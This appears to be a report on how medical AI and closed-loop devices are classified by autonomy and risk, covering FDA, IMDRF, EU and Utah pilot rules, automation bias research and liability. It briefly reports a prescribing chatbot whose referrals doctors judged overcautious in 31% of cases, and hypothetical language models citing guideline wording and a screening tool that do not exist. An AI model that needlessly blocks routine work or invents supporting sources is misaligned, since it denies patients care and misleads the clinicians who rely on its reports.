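Two documents deal with these systems without assigning them numbered autonomy levels. One is IEC 60601-1-10, a 2007 international standard for developing medical closed-loop controllers. It applies to controllers of any design, including adaptive ones and neural networks, according to iTeh Standards' *EN 60601-1-10* (2008). Manufacturers must specify how the system behaves, including its fallback mode, and analyse disturbances that could upset it. The standard also covers alarms, ease of use and data recording. In the introduction to the current edition, IEC (2020) warns that ordinary software testing may not ensure acceptable risk in every clinical condition.

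The FDA guidance of September 2023 recommends following the standard but isn't legally binding. It uses the phrase "level of automation" for how much a user takes part in a particular decision, but doesn't define a scale. It recommends that makers instead describe each automatic mode, what the user can set, and whether the machine chooses the treatment target itself. The last item concerns the machine's authority, which most of the numbered schemes don't cover separately.

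The guidance also covers the risk that a clinician with little to do will check less often, trust the machine too much, lose track of the patient's condition or forget how to do the job by hand. Makers should therefore consider how quickly users can react and what they need to know when they take over, such as how much of the drug the patient has already had. They should then verify that users can carry out the fallback. A J3016 level records what the designer expects the user to do but requires no such test.

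A controller that works well can hide a problem. Suppose a patient is bleeding internally and a closed loop keeps her blood pressure normal by giving more and more noradrenaline. The pressure alarm stays silent because the pressure is on target. Without the controller, the falling pressure would have brought a nurse to the bedside. The FDA therefore recommends that the machine display how much treatment it is giving, with an alarm if necessary, as well as the value it is controlling.

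### Who is in control of a sedated patient?

In each of these systems, a clinician sets the goal and handles emergencies, while the machine makes some or all of the small adjustments.

| System | Clinician sets | Machine adjusts | Rescuer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sedasys | Dose rate | Propofol, downwards only, and oxygen | A dedicated team member, then an on-site anaesthesia professional |
| BIS-guided propofol | Target BIS | Propofol, up and down | The anaesthetist in the room |
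| SmartCare | When to start weaning, and when to remove the tube | Pressure support, up and down | Intensive care staff |
| INTELLiVENT-ASV | Patient's condition and target ranges | Breaths, oxygen and pressure, up and down | Intensive care staff |

The driving levels fit these systems poorly. If the level depends on who must watch, Sedasys and BIS-guided propofol are both at Level 2, because a trained person has to monitor the patient throughout, even though the BIS controller can deepen anaesthesia by itself and Sedasys could only lighten sedation. INTELLiVENT-ASV looks more like Level 3, since staff often respond to alarms instead of watching every breath. That would put it above the BIS controller, although both choose their own adjustments within limits a clinician has set.

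Taking over from Sedasys also involves different work from taking over a car. A driver who takes over at Level 3 steers and brakes, as the car had been doing. A nurse who takes over from Sedasys has to choose a new dose, but may also have to open the patient's airway and push air into the lungs with a mask, because propofol already in the body keeps acting after the machine stops the infusion. Someone could be very good at setting a propofol pump and still be unable to do this in time.

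The FDA refused Sedasys in 2010 and approved it in 2013. The agency attributed its change of mind to better training and to having an anaesthesia professional on site, not to a more capable controller. Sedasys would have had the same level both times on a scale based only on what the machine did.

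## Risk categories compared with autonomy levels

For medical software, regulators already have a scheme that starts from the harm a wrong answer could do. It comes from *Software as a Medical Device* (2014), published by IMDRF, a voluntary group of medical device regulators from around the world. IMDRF offered the scheme as a common vocabulary, not a legal classification, but American and European regulators both refer to it.

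### Nine cells, four categories

One of the two factors IMDRF uses to sort software is the purpose of the information it provides. Software that treats or diagnoses, a category that includes screening, leads to immediate or near-term action. Software that drives clinical management guides the next test or treatment, for example by triaging patients or helping a doctor reach a diagnosis. Software that informs clinical management does not trigger near-term action.

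The other factor is the patient's condition. In a critical condition, accurate or timely action is vital to avoid death or long-term disability. In a serious one, mistakes can lead to unnecessary procedures or irreversible harm, but there is normally some time to act. A non-serious condition changes slowly and predictably and needs only minor treatment.

| Patient's condition | Treat or diagnose | Drive management | Inform management |
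|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IV | III | II |
| Serious | III | II | I |
| Non-serious | II | I | I |

Software that decides whether a skin lesion is malignant is in Category IV, the highest-impact category, because it diagnoses a disease that may be life-threatening. Software that tracks the lesion's growth, as one of several things a doctor considers, is in Category III. Software that predicts the risk of migraine in healthy people is in Category I.

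Each risk category in the table is the sum of the scores for purpose and severity, each from 1 to 3, minus 2, with a minimum of 1. One step down in purpose therefore cancels one step up in severity, a weighting based on judgement rather than measurement. For example, helping to diagnose a critical condition falls in the same category as diagnosing a serious one outright.

### What each scheme leaves out

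Suppose the invented ECG program finds atrial fibrillation, classed here as a serious condition, and proposes a blood thinner. If a doctor must sign the prescription, the program drives clinical management and is in Category II. If the order goes to the pharmacy after an hour unless a doctor cancels it, the program is arguably treating the patient, which puts it in Category III. If the order goes immediately, the program is still in Category III. The matrix separates advice from treatment, but it doesn't take into account whether a doctor has time to cancel the order.

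Suppose the program instead proposes a remedy for a minor complaint. The doctor's role does not change in any of the three versions, so the autonomy levels stay the same. Each risk category falls by one because a mistake would do less harm.

IMDRF's list of factors that affect patient safety includes how far users rely on the output and whether they can spot an error. It left these factors out of the risk category because a maker's statement of intended use doesn't generally identify them.

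The matrix still takes some account of whether users can check the software's recommendations, because its rows describe the user's circumstances as well as the disease. A condition counts as serious rather than critical partly because the user has time to notice a bad recommendation. IMDRF also treats a serious condition as critical if lay people use the software without a specialist's support.

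### Four systems on both scales

The next table applies IMDRF's definitions and Bitterman, Aerts and Mak's autonomy levels to four systems. The retinal screener is IDx-DR. The stroke alert checks a brain scan for signs of a stroke and notifies a specialist if it finds any, while a radiologist still reads every scan. The skin-check app uses a phone photograph to tell its user whether a mole looks malignant. The insulin controller is a hybrid closed loop.

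| System | Purpose and condition | IMDRF category | Bitterman level | Who can catch a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retinal screener | Diagnose, serious | III | 3 after a positive result, 4 after a negative one | An eye specialist after a positive result, nobody after a negative one |
| Stroke alert | Drive, critical | III | 2 | The radiologist |
| Skin-check app | Diagnose, critical | IV | 4 | Nobody, unless the user sees a doctor anyway |
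| Insulin controller | Treat, critical | IV, by extension | 3, with the patient as backup | The patient |

The retinal screener and the stroke alert are in the same risk category but differ greatly in autonomy. If the stroke alert does not fire, a radiologist still looks at the scan, though perhaps later than she should. A patient whose retinal screening finds nothing is sent home until the next screening a year later, without a clinician reviewing the images.

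The skin-check app and the insulin controller are both in Category IV, but for different reasons. The app can't do anything to its user's body, but it is in this category because she has no second reading to compare with its answer. The insulin controller is there because it doses its user every few minutes, even though she can see her glucose and suspend the pump.

Programs at the same autonomy level can also fall into different risk categories. A doctor might interpret the output of two assistive programs in the same way, even though one distinguishes a blocked artery from a bleed in a stroke patient and the other helps diagnose an irregular heartbeat. IMDRF puts the stroke program in Category IV and the heart program in Category II. Nobody checks a negative result from either the skin-check app or the retinal screener, so both are at Bitterman's Level 4, but the app is in Category IV and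 the screener is in Category III.

These placements are less certain than they look in the table. If the retinal screener only identifies early signs of disease, it counts as driving management and falls to Category II. If blindness counts as the kind of long-term disability that makes a condition critical, the screener rises to Category IV. Two careful raters could therefore agree on what the software does and still place it two categories apart.

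The insulin controller is even harder to categorize, because IMDRF excluded software that drives a hardware device, even though its definition of treating includes connecting to other medical devices. The closest example IMDRF gives is a calculator that tells a patient how much insulin to take with a meal. IMDRF puts this calculator in Category II, reasoning that treatment isn't normally time-critical. The FDA uses almost the same example in its 2026 guidance but calls the decision time-critical. The FDA's view seems more realistic for a drug that can make someone unconscious within hours.

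### IMDRF's wider description of risk

IMDRF's *Characterization Considerations for Medical Device Software and Software-Specific Risk* (2025), known as N81, supplements the matrix. It covers all software that is a medical device or part of one, so it does apply to the insulin controller. It lists 15 features that a maker should consider describing, including the patients, the user, the setting, the data source, how well the software can explain its output, and how updates are delivered.

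Autonomy is one of the 15, with four possible values:

| Degree of autonomy | What happens to the output |
|---|---|
| Non-autonomous | A user considers it when deciding |
| Supervised | It takes effect without approval, but a user watches and can intervene |
| Conditionally autonomous | It takes effect without a user only in some cases |
| Autonomous | It takes effect without a user's intervention |

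Conditional autonomy is the useful addition. IMDRF's example is software that filters out normal findings by itself and sends abnormal ones to a clinician, as ChestLink does. The term also fits the retinal screener. The insulin controller counts as supervised, and the stroke alert counts as non-autonomous for treatment, although nobody approves the alert itself.

The skin-check app is non-autonomous by the definition because its user considers the result and decides what to do, yet no professional is involved. IMDRF partly addresses this gap by suggesting that makers describe autonomy for clinical users specifically, and by asking whether the person in the loop is a health professional.

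IMDRF treats autonomy as a factor in risk but gives it no fixed weight. In its worked example, software searches health records for people with prediabetes, an early warning of diabetes, and shows doctors only those above a threshold. IMDRF recognises that the software could wrongly filter people out, but judges the impact fairly low because prediabetes isn't urgent and routine care offers other chances to find it. The same filtering would be much more dangerous if the software were looking for a fast-growing cancer.

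N81 also widens the idea of harm to include indirect harm, such as a biased or late result that makes care less effective. It sets no risk categories of its own, and IMDRF doubts that completely rigid ones are always possible or useful, since the features depend on each other and vary in importance between products.

### Rule 11 and the AI Act

The European Union needs risk categories because they determine who must assess a medical device before it goes on sale. It places each device in Class I, IIa, IIb or III. Makers can generally certify Class I software themselves, but an independent body must assess software in the higher classes.

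Under Rule 11 of the EU's Medical Device Regulation, software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in Class IIa. It moves to IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in health or a surgical intervention, and to III if they could cause death or irreversible deterioration. The rule's wording does not make the class depend on whether a doctor checks the output, so ChestLink's class would be the same whether it signs reports alone or a physician validates each one, as at Leiden.

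A neighbouring provision, Rule 22, does take autonomy into account. It puts treatment devices in Class III if a built-in diagnostic function largely determines how the device manages the patient, and it gives closed-loop systems as an example. European law therefore considers autonomy when classifying treatment devices but not diagnostic software.

Manufacturers have complained that Rule 11 puts software in higher classes than its risk justifies. Bitkom's *Medical devices and in vitro diagnostics* (2026), a position paper from the German digital industry association, calls this systematic "up-classification". In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a revision that would bring the rule closer to IMDRF's matrix. Software would start in Class I and move to a higher class only if certain exceptions applied, according to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals. *Targeted revision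 of EU MDR Rule 11 for medical device software*, from the industry group COCIR, objects that "inform", "drive" and "risk of causing" are still too open to interpretation. The uncertainty over the retinal screener's category suggests that this complaint is fair.

The device class also largely decides how the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, applies. According to the law firm Osborne Clarke, a medical device is high-risk under the Act if the AI is the device or a safety component of it, and if device law requires an independent assessment. Moving a diagnostic program down to Class I could therefore also free it from most of the Act's high-risk duties.

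The Commission also wanted to exempt medical devices from those duties altogether. The Council and the European Parliament rejected this in May 2026, according to another law firm, Gleiss Lutz, so makers will have to comply with both the Act and device law. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, published that July, does let the Commission limit duties under the Act where device law already gives equal protection. It also postponed the high-risk duties to 2 August 2028 for AI in medical devices and to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

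One of those duties is human oversight, which Article 14 of the AI Act requires in proportion to the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use. A system's risk therefore determines whether the Act requires oversight, and its autonomy helps determine how much.

### Can the doctor see why?

American law applies a different test to software that advises doctors. In 2016 Congress excluded some of this software from the definition of a medical device, and FDA's nonbinding guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), explains how the agency interprets the exclusion.

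Software must meet four criteria to avoid regulation as a medical device. It can't analyse medical images or the signals and patterns that come from sensors or laboratory tests. It must work with medical information, such as a diagnosis in the patient's record. It must support a health professional's decision, not a patient's. And the professional must be able to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that she doesn't rely mainly on the software.

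The last criterion concerns how well a doctor can check the program's advice, and has little to do with how dangerous a mistake would be. In an FDA example, a program that ranks cancer drugs using a database of clinical studies isn't a device if it shows the doctor the full studies, the strength of each one and those that best match her patient. A program that ranks treatments for depression in the same way, but doesn't show her this material, is a device, even though bad advice on chemotherapy could easily do more harm.

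The FDA considers both time pressure and the level of automation, because people in a hurry are more likely to accept a machine's suggestion without question. A program that predicts a patient's future risk of heart trouble from her weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test may be exempt from FDA oversight, but one that predicts her risk for the next 24 hours is not.

All four systems in the comparison remain devices because each analyses an image or a sensor signal. The stroke alert would still be a device even if it used only written records, because it supports an urgent decision. A hospital therefore can't use the FDA's test to determine which of the four leave the final decision to a doctor.

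Generative AI makes the test harder to rely on. Xu (2026) points out in *From “assistant” to “autonomous”* that a language model's explanation is another output and may not reflect how the model reached its answer. The explanation may also cite a real study that doesn't support the claim. A doctor who carefully reviews the stated basis could still be misled unless she checks every source.

The FDA's 2019 draft of the same policy sorted software partly by the severity of the condition (critical, serious or non-serious), according to the law firm AGG. The final 2022 version dropped the references to IMDRF, the National Law Review reported. The 2026 guidance cites the matrix only as a source of further information.

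### One grade or two?

The case for a combined grade is that risk and autonomy both affect the expected harm to patients, which is roughly the number of wrong outputs, times the share that nobody catches, times the damage each one does. The matrix deals mainly with the damage, and autonomy levels deal mainly with the chance that someone catches the error. Regulators have to combine the two when they decide how much evidence to demand. A single grade would do this openly and in the same way for every product.

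The number of people who could catch an error doesn't determine how many errors they catch. Suppose a program gives 20 wrong answers per 1,000 patients. A doctor who checks carefully might stop 15 of them, while one who approves everything stops none, yet the program would be officially classed as assistive in both cases. Xu describes a hypothetical triage chatbot whose suicide-risk ratings are nominally subject to review, although clinicians accept 99% of its "low-risk" results. Xu would grade such a tool by how free it is from meaningful review in practice, not by its official class.

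A combined grade would make this problem worse, because a maker could lower the grade by adding a doctor who clicks "approve". With separate grades, adding the doctor would change the autonomy grade but not the severity grade. IMDRF gives some support to separate grades in N81, which recommends categorising software by the risk it poses before any safety measures are applied. However, a doctor's review can count as either a safety measure or part of the intended use, depending on how the maker describes it.

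A combined scheme would also be hard to write. Combining the nine cells with N81's four degrees of autonomy gives 36 combinations, and someone would have to decide, for example, whether an unchecked migraine program ranks above or below a well-checked stroke program. A Commission official told RAPS that putting the nine-cell matrix into words is already very complicated.

Stating the risk category and the autonomy level separately seems more useful to anyone who has to use the software. A hospital that saw the stroke alert labelled "Category III, non-autonomous" would know that it needs a radiologist to read every scan promptly. A clinic that saw the retinal screener labelled "Category III, conditionally autonomous" would know that it needs some way to find patients who were wrongly sent home.

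## The same software at different levels

A hospital can change a program's role without changing its code. For example, a hypothetical program might score each chest X-ray for signs of disease and flag those that score above a fixed cut-off. The hospital could use it as a second opinion after a radiologist has read the X-ray, or as a filter, so that the radiologist sees only flagged X-rays. It could also skip the radiologist's review and have the program order a CT scan for every flagged X-ray.

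| Question | Second opinion | Filter | No review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who proposes? | Radiologist, then program | Program | Program |
| Who chooses? | Radiologist | Program if unflagged, radiologist if flagged | Program |
| Who carries it out? | Radiologist reports and orders any scan | Program reports if unflagged, radiologist if flagged | Program reports and orders any scan |
| Who watches? | Radiologist and program check each other | Radiologist, for flagged X-rays only | Nobody before the CT scan |
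| Who takes over on failure? | Radiologist | Radiologist if flagged, otherwise nobody | Nobody, unless the hospital names someone |

Suppose that 50 of 1,000 X-rays show disease, that the program misses 5 of those, and that the radiologist misses one in ten of the diseased X-rays she reads, regardless of the program's result. If the program gives a second opinion and she accepts its correct flags, together they miss about one diseased X-ray in every 2,000 X-rays. If the program filters the X-rays before she reads them, it discards 5 diseased ones and she misses another 4 or 5. If no one reviews its results, it misses 5, but every false alarm leads to a CT scan. Filtering therefore misses almost twice as many sick patients as using the program without a doctor. A flag would probably make her look harder, so the real gap would be smaller.

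Hospitals already use the same program in different roles. The MASAI trial used one program to choose the number of readers and to mark findings for them. ChestLink was built to sign normal reports on its own, but doctors at Leiden validate them.

These cases suggest that autonomy is a property of the whole arrangement of people, software and rules. The software still limits which arrangements are possible. Sedasys could not raise the dose above the rate the team had chosen, so no hospital policy could have allowed it to do so.

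### Utah's acne pilot

Utah has made changes of this kind official policy. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can relax a state rule for one company and one product for a limited time, if the agency that regulates the profession agrees. In October 2026 Nolla Health announced a pilot in which its app diagnoses acne and issues a first prescription. An adult patient answers questions and scans her face from five angles, and the app produces a treatment plan in 10 to 15 minutes. It can prescribe only creams and other topical drugs, and it must block or refer pregnant patients and those with severe acne.

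ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) describes three stages. The last two columns here apply the definitions in the revised CPT Appendix S and in Bitterman, Aerts and Mak's scale.

| Stage | Doctors' review | Appendix S | Bitterman |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 100 patients | Two doctors independently approve every prescription before it goes out | Autonomous, Level I | 2 |
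| Up to 500 patients | A doctor reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | Autonomous, Level III | 3 |
| After that | A doctor reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every case with a side effect or referral to a doctor | Autonomous, Level III | 3 |

Moving between stages requires no change to the software. If the state approves the move, the same prescription for the same face is advice for the 100th patient and an order for the 101st. Both scales put the last two stages at the same level, although the share of cases routinely reviewed falls from all of them to one in ten.

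To advance, Nolla needs 95% agreement with the doctors, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. The absence of serious events proves little in a small group. If 3% of patients would suffer one, there would still be about a one-in-twenty chance of seeing none among the first 100. That uncertainty matters far more for a heart drug than for an acne cream.

The software can also return to a lower level. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that a critical failure or severe adverse event pauses a pilot's autonomous operation and returns it to full review by doctors. If the state ends an agreement, the old rule applies again and the software loses its permission to prescribe, even if it works well.

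### Renewing old prescriptions

An earlier pilot, begun in January 2026, lets a chatbot called Doctronic renew prescriptions that a clinician has already written. Patients pay $4, and the service covers about 190 medicines. The chatbot can't start a drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. Doctors employed by the company review the first 250 requests in each group of medicines before the prescriptions go to a pharmacy, and the next 1,000 afterwards, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026). The law firm Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* describes random checks of about 10% of renewals after the initial review.

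The state originally let Doctronic advance after 250 prescriptions in total across 190 medicines, so prescriptions for common blood-pressure pills alone could have qualified it to renew everything else without waiting for a doctor. Now each group of medicines advances separately. Doctronic can therefore operate at different autonomy levels for the same patient. If a patient requests two renewals in one evening, one could go straight to the pharmacist while the other waits for a doctor.

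In May the state published results from the first five months, when doctors still reviewed every request. The chatbot recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations, as TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports. It referred the other 28% to a doctor, who considered 31% of the referrals overcautious. For 1,000 requests, the figures work out like this:

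| Chatbot's choice | Doctor agreed | Doctor disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | 655 | 65, wanting more information |
| Refer to a doctor | 193 | 87, calling it overcautious |

Under the later phases, those 65 renewals would go to a pharmacist without a doctor's approval. The pharmacist can still send a renewal back to a doctor, but may not know what information is missing. Some of the doctors wanted laboratory results. Nonalgorithmic cites a commentary in JAMA Internal Medicine that found no public evidence that the chatbot can see such results or doctors' notes. A doctor's review therefore adds information as well as judgement, and making the chatbot more careful wouldn't supply the missing information.

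The 65 weren't necessarily unsafe. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a presentation to the medical board, reports that reviewers agreed with the chatbot as often as they agreed with each other. The state's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page, written about three months into the pilot, mentions no serious incidents and rates the disagreements as "minor-to-moderate risk" or lower. It also says the state had no robust evidence of benefit yet.

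How reviewers count agreement can determine whether a system advances. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that either a first or a second doctor found renewal appropriate in 97% of cases. Under Nolla's 95% rule, Doctronic would fail on the first doctor's 91% but pass on the combined 97%. The reviewers worked for Doctronic, though the state has since begun an independent review. Legion Health's pilot for psychiatric medicines requires more than 98% agreement over the first 250 requests and more than 99% over the next 1,000, according to the Utah Department of Commerce.

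Later figures are harder to interpret. Nonalgorithmic, citing the broadcaster KUER, reports 2,317 requests from January to September, of which the AI "completed" fewer than 600, but doesn't define "completed". It could mean that the AI recommended the renewal to a doctor, which would make it an adviser, or that it sent the renewal to the pharmacy, which would give it the final say. Reviewers also flagged safety concerns with 13 renewals where both doctors disagreed with the AI.

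In April, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board objected to the pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) defended it on the grounds that doctors were reviewing every request in the first phase. This was a fair defence of the arrangement at the time but a poor one of the later phases, which are meant to reduce that review. The consumer group Public Citizen's *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) similarly criticised the staged design for making human review occasional instead of continuous.

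Every renewal carries the name of a licensed doctor, who is formally in charge whether they approve it directly or set the protocol that the AI follows. The name shows who is accountable, but not whether anyone looked at the request.

### What a doctor's review adds

Even when a doctor looks, she may accept a wrong answer. Researchers call this automation bias and have studied it in aviation, nuclear power and medicine. A 2012 review by Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt found that wrong decisions were about 26% more likely with wrong advice from clinical software than with no advice.

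In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues later measured the effect by giving 27 radiologists mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from AI. In the main set, 12 of the 40 suggestions were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Experience helped, but even the most experienced fell from 82% to 46%. Real software is usually wrong less often than this, which could either reduce the harm to doctors' accuracy or make them less alert to errors.

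In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested 457 hospital clinicians on written cases of acute breathing failure. Without AI, their diagnoses were 73% accurate. Standard AI advice raised accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, while deliberately biased advice lowered it by 11.3. Showing the clinicians which parts of an image had influenced the biased AI did not significantly help.

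Training may not solve the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), by Qazi, Ali and colleagues, describes a randomised trial of 44 doctors who had taken a course on using AI. Those given advice with deliberate errors in half of the cases scored 73% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for those given error-free advice.

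The order of reading matters too. For *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays. Some saw the AI's findings at the start, and others only after recording their own. Those who answered first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, so answering first makes the human opinion more independent but not always more accurate. It also took the radiologists no longer, which answers a common objection to it.

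Evidence on time pressure is mixed. In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in tissue images. Wrong AI advice overturned an initially correct estimate in 7% of cases. They report that time pressure did not make this more frequent but seemed to make the resulting errors larger. AI still improved the experts' overall performance.

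These experiments used test cases, so no patient was at risk and the doctors may have taken less care than usual. They can't show how many bad renewals a doctor in Utah would catch. But they make it unsafe to assume that a doctor's approval means the prescription was checked effectively.

### Why makers want a fixed level

J3016 sets a level by the maker's design intent, and medicine has good reasons to do the same. Regulators have to decide what evidence to demand before anyone uses a product, when they can't yet see how it will be used. A maker can't design alarms or write instructions for a level that changes with each hospital's habits. If the level depended on use, a careless hospital could raise it and leave the maker responsible for an untested use.

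Classifying software by its designed level also makes misuse visible. If a hospital's doctors approve all of the software's output without reading it, the label "assistive" describes their work poorly but still shows what they were supposed to do. Relabelling the software "autonomous" might make their neglect look like a permitted use.

This argument better supports fixing a level for each intended use than for each program. Utah's agreements also fix the roles in advance, but separately for each stage. A maker could likewise test and label its software for two workflows, each with its own level. Shujaat classifies dental AI by task but accepts that his examples may move to a neighbouring level depending on how a clinic uses them.

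Even a separate label for each workflow wouldn't show whether people use the software as instructed. An X-ray program approved only as a second opinion becomes a filter if radiologists stop looking at scans it hasn't flagged. The EU's highest court similarly considered more than the formal division of roles when it ruled on the credit scores of the German company SCHUFA.

### Recording both levels

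Xu proposes basing the tier on the software's technical design, its place in the workflow, its regulatory class, how people use it and the institution's policy. Human review would count as meaningful only if the reviewer had enough time and information, was competent to judge the output, and didn't accept almost everything.

Xu provisionally suggests that regulators should reconsider a program's tier if clinicians accept more than 95% of its recommendations. By contrast, Utah requires at least 95% agreement before it lets Nolla reduce review. Either approach could be right, because doctors agree with software both when it is good and when they have stopped checking.

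The override rate, the share of recommendations that doctors change or reject, isn't enough to settle this. Suppose two clinics each review 1,000 recommendations from the same program, and 30 of them are wrong.

| Measure | Clinic A | Clinic B |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations overridden | 40 | 40 |
| Typical review time | 90 seconds | 6 seconds |
| Errors caught | 24 of 30 | 3 of 30 |
| Correct recommendations overridden | 16 | 37 |

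Both clinics accept 96% of the recommendations, so both would pass Utah's test and trigger Xu's. But 6 wrong recommendations reach patients at Clinic A and 27 at Clinic B. The software is designed for the assistive level at both clinics, but in practice it runs almost without review at Clinic B.

Review time is easy to log but is only a rough sign of how much care a doctor took, since an expert may need six seconds for a simple renewal. The number of errors doctors catch is the most informative measure but the hardest to get, because someone has to know which recommendations were wrong. A clinic could plant test cases with known answers, or ask independent doctors to judge a random sample without seeing the program's advice. It would also need to record how many cases reached a doctor, and whether the doctor saw them before or after treatment began.

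Utah requires pilots like Nolla's to report agreement with doctors, referrals, complaints and times when a safety rule stopped the software. The state's published list does not include review time or errors caught. Outside auditors and academic groups also examine the decision logs, and they could measure errors by judging the cases afresh instead of counting how often the company's doctors agreed with the software.

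## Who pays when an automated decision causes harm

The gap between a program's official role and how people use it matters most when a patient has been harmed and someone has to decide who pays. Several proposals would base liability on autonomy level, so that the maker pays more as the doctor does less. Under current law, liability mostly depends on other things, such as whether somebody was careless and how the product reached the market.

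### Malpractice, defects and the doctor in between

*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) explains that a patient who brings a malpractice claim against a doctor or hospital generally has to prove three things in both the United States and Germany: the doctor owed her a duty of care, the doctor breached it, and the breach caused her injury. A breach means doing something that a reasonably careful doctor would not have done in the same circumstances. Doctors therefore don't pay for every wrong diagnosis. A radiologist who misses a tumour that most careful colleagues would also have missed has probably not breached her duty.

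Product liability lets a patient sue the maker of a defective product. The defect may be a fault in one unit, an unreasonably dangerous design or a missing warning. Under strict liability, the patient has to prove the defect and the injury it caused, but not that the maker was careless. Whether software counts as a product is still unclear in many US states, according to Xu. A patient can also sue a developer for ordinary negligence. *Autonomous AI systems in the face of liability, regulations and costs* (Saenz, Harned and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a developer that fails to keep its test data separate from its training data.

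In the United States, the learned intermediary doctrine often protects the makers of prescription drugs and medical devices from claims about missing warnings, because it requires them to warn the doctor, not the patient. Xu gives two reasons for the doctrine. A doctor can turn a general warning into advice for a particular patient, and makers once had no practical way to reach patients directly. Neither reason fits a language model well, because the developer is better placed than the doctor to know when the model invents evidence, and software can show a warning to anyone. The doctrine fits software like IDx-DR even less well, because no doctor interprets the result.

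In Xu's main example, an 82-year-old who weighs 58 kg and has poor kidney function needs the blood thinner apixaban. Patients who meet at least two of three criteria for age, weight and kidney function should get 2.5 mg twice a day, and this patient meets all three. A language model reads the record correctly but recommends 5 mg, citing guideline wording that doesn't exist. A busy doctor approves the dose, and the patient has a severe bleed. In Xu's view, the doctor is primarily liable under current law for failing to check the citation. Holding the doctor liable for missing the invented wording seems harsh, but less so for the wrong dose, which the doctor could have checked against the drug's label.

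Courts have begun to adjust the doctrine. In *Himes v. Somatics* (2024), a medical device case, the Supreme Court of California kept the doctrine but held that a patient no longer had to prove that a stronger warning would have changed the doctor's decision. She can instead show that the doctor would have passed the warning on and that a prudent patient would then have refused the treatment. In *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical* (2017), Washington's highest court held that the maker of the da Vinci robot had to warn both the surgeon and the hospital that bought it. Neither device made clinical decisions, so these rulings give only indirect guidance about software that does.

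### Proposals that tie payment to autonomy

Bitterman, Aerts and Mak would hold the clinician liable for errors with assistive software, because she makes the final judgement. For autonomous software, they cite the American Medical Association's recommendation that the developer be liable. At Level 3, where a clinician stands by as backup, liability would depend on whether the software caused the error directly or the clinician caused it after stepping in.

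Responsibility for errors at a handover is harder to divide. Suppose a sedation machine is late to detect that a patient has stopped breathing, and the nurse it alerts then takes too long to open the airway. Each delay might have been harmless without the other. A rule that assigns responsibility by finding a single cause doesn't work well here, and many Level 3 accidents would probably happen at handovers.

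The American Medical Association's policies, set out in *Artificial Intelligence Scope of Practice* (2026), start from a more general principle, that liability should fall on whoever is best placed to know the risks and prevent the harm. Under these policies, developers of autonomous systems must accept liability for system failures and misdiagnoses, and should carry insurance. A hospital or insurer that requires doctors to use a system is liable if the requirement prevents the doctors from reducing the risk. Doctors who had no reason to know of concerns about a system's quality or safety shouldn't be liable for its performance.

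The association represents doctors, and all these rules move costs away from them. The principle is still sound, since a doctor can't test a developer's training data or fix its software. But how it applies depends on the word "autonomous", which the association also uses in its billing codes. Under the revised Appendix S, software can be autonomous at Level I even though a doctor must judge each recommendation before anyone acts on it. A developer could reasonably argue that the doctor should pay for a mistake she approved, while the doctor could reply that the association itself classifies the software as autonomous.

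Xu would base liability on how far a system is free from meaningful review, and a routine click on "approve" wouldn't count as such review. The framework has three tiers:

| Tier | What the system does | Who is primarily liable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Summarises records, drafts messages or sorts appointments | The hospital or clinic |
| 2 | Recommends a diagnosis or treatment that a doctor must approve | The doctor and the developer, in proportion |
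| 3 | Acts without meaningful review | The developer, under strict liability |

At Tier 2, the developer's share depends on a three-part test. The output must be wrong and potentially harmful, it must come with false support such as an invented citation, and a competent doctor must have had no realistic chance to check it in the time available. The apixaban error clearly meets the first two parts but might not meet the third. If a developer met eight conditions, including independent testing and public reporting of such errors, its product would be presumed not defective. This presumption wouldn't apply at Tier 3.

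At Tier 3, the patient would sue the developer, which could then try to recover money from the hospital or from the company that connected the software to the hospital's records. Xu's reason is that a patient can't easily find out which of them caused the error. The framework would also require a secure log of the model version, its sources, its output, what the doctor did with the output and how long the doctor took. The log would help to divide the cost among the parties, but it could also be used as evidence against a doctor who approved a recommendation within seconds.

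Xu's suicide-risk chatbot shows how a system can change tiers. The clinic assigns a review only when a rating exceeds a threshold, and clinicians accept 99% of the chatbot's low-risk ratings. The chatbot rates a patient as low-risk, citing a screening tool that doesn't exist, and the patient later dies by suicide. Xu concludes that the system is officially at Tier 2 but works like Tier 3, so the developer might face strict liability.

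The missing review supports this conclusion better than the 99% figure does. Suicide is rare, so even a useless program that rated everyone low-risk would be right about nearly all patients, and careful clinicians would accept nearly all its ratings. The developer might also have had no say in the clinic's threshold. Making the developer pay first could still be sensible, because it would then have a reason to check how its customers use the chatbot.

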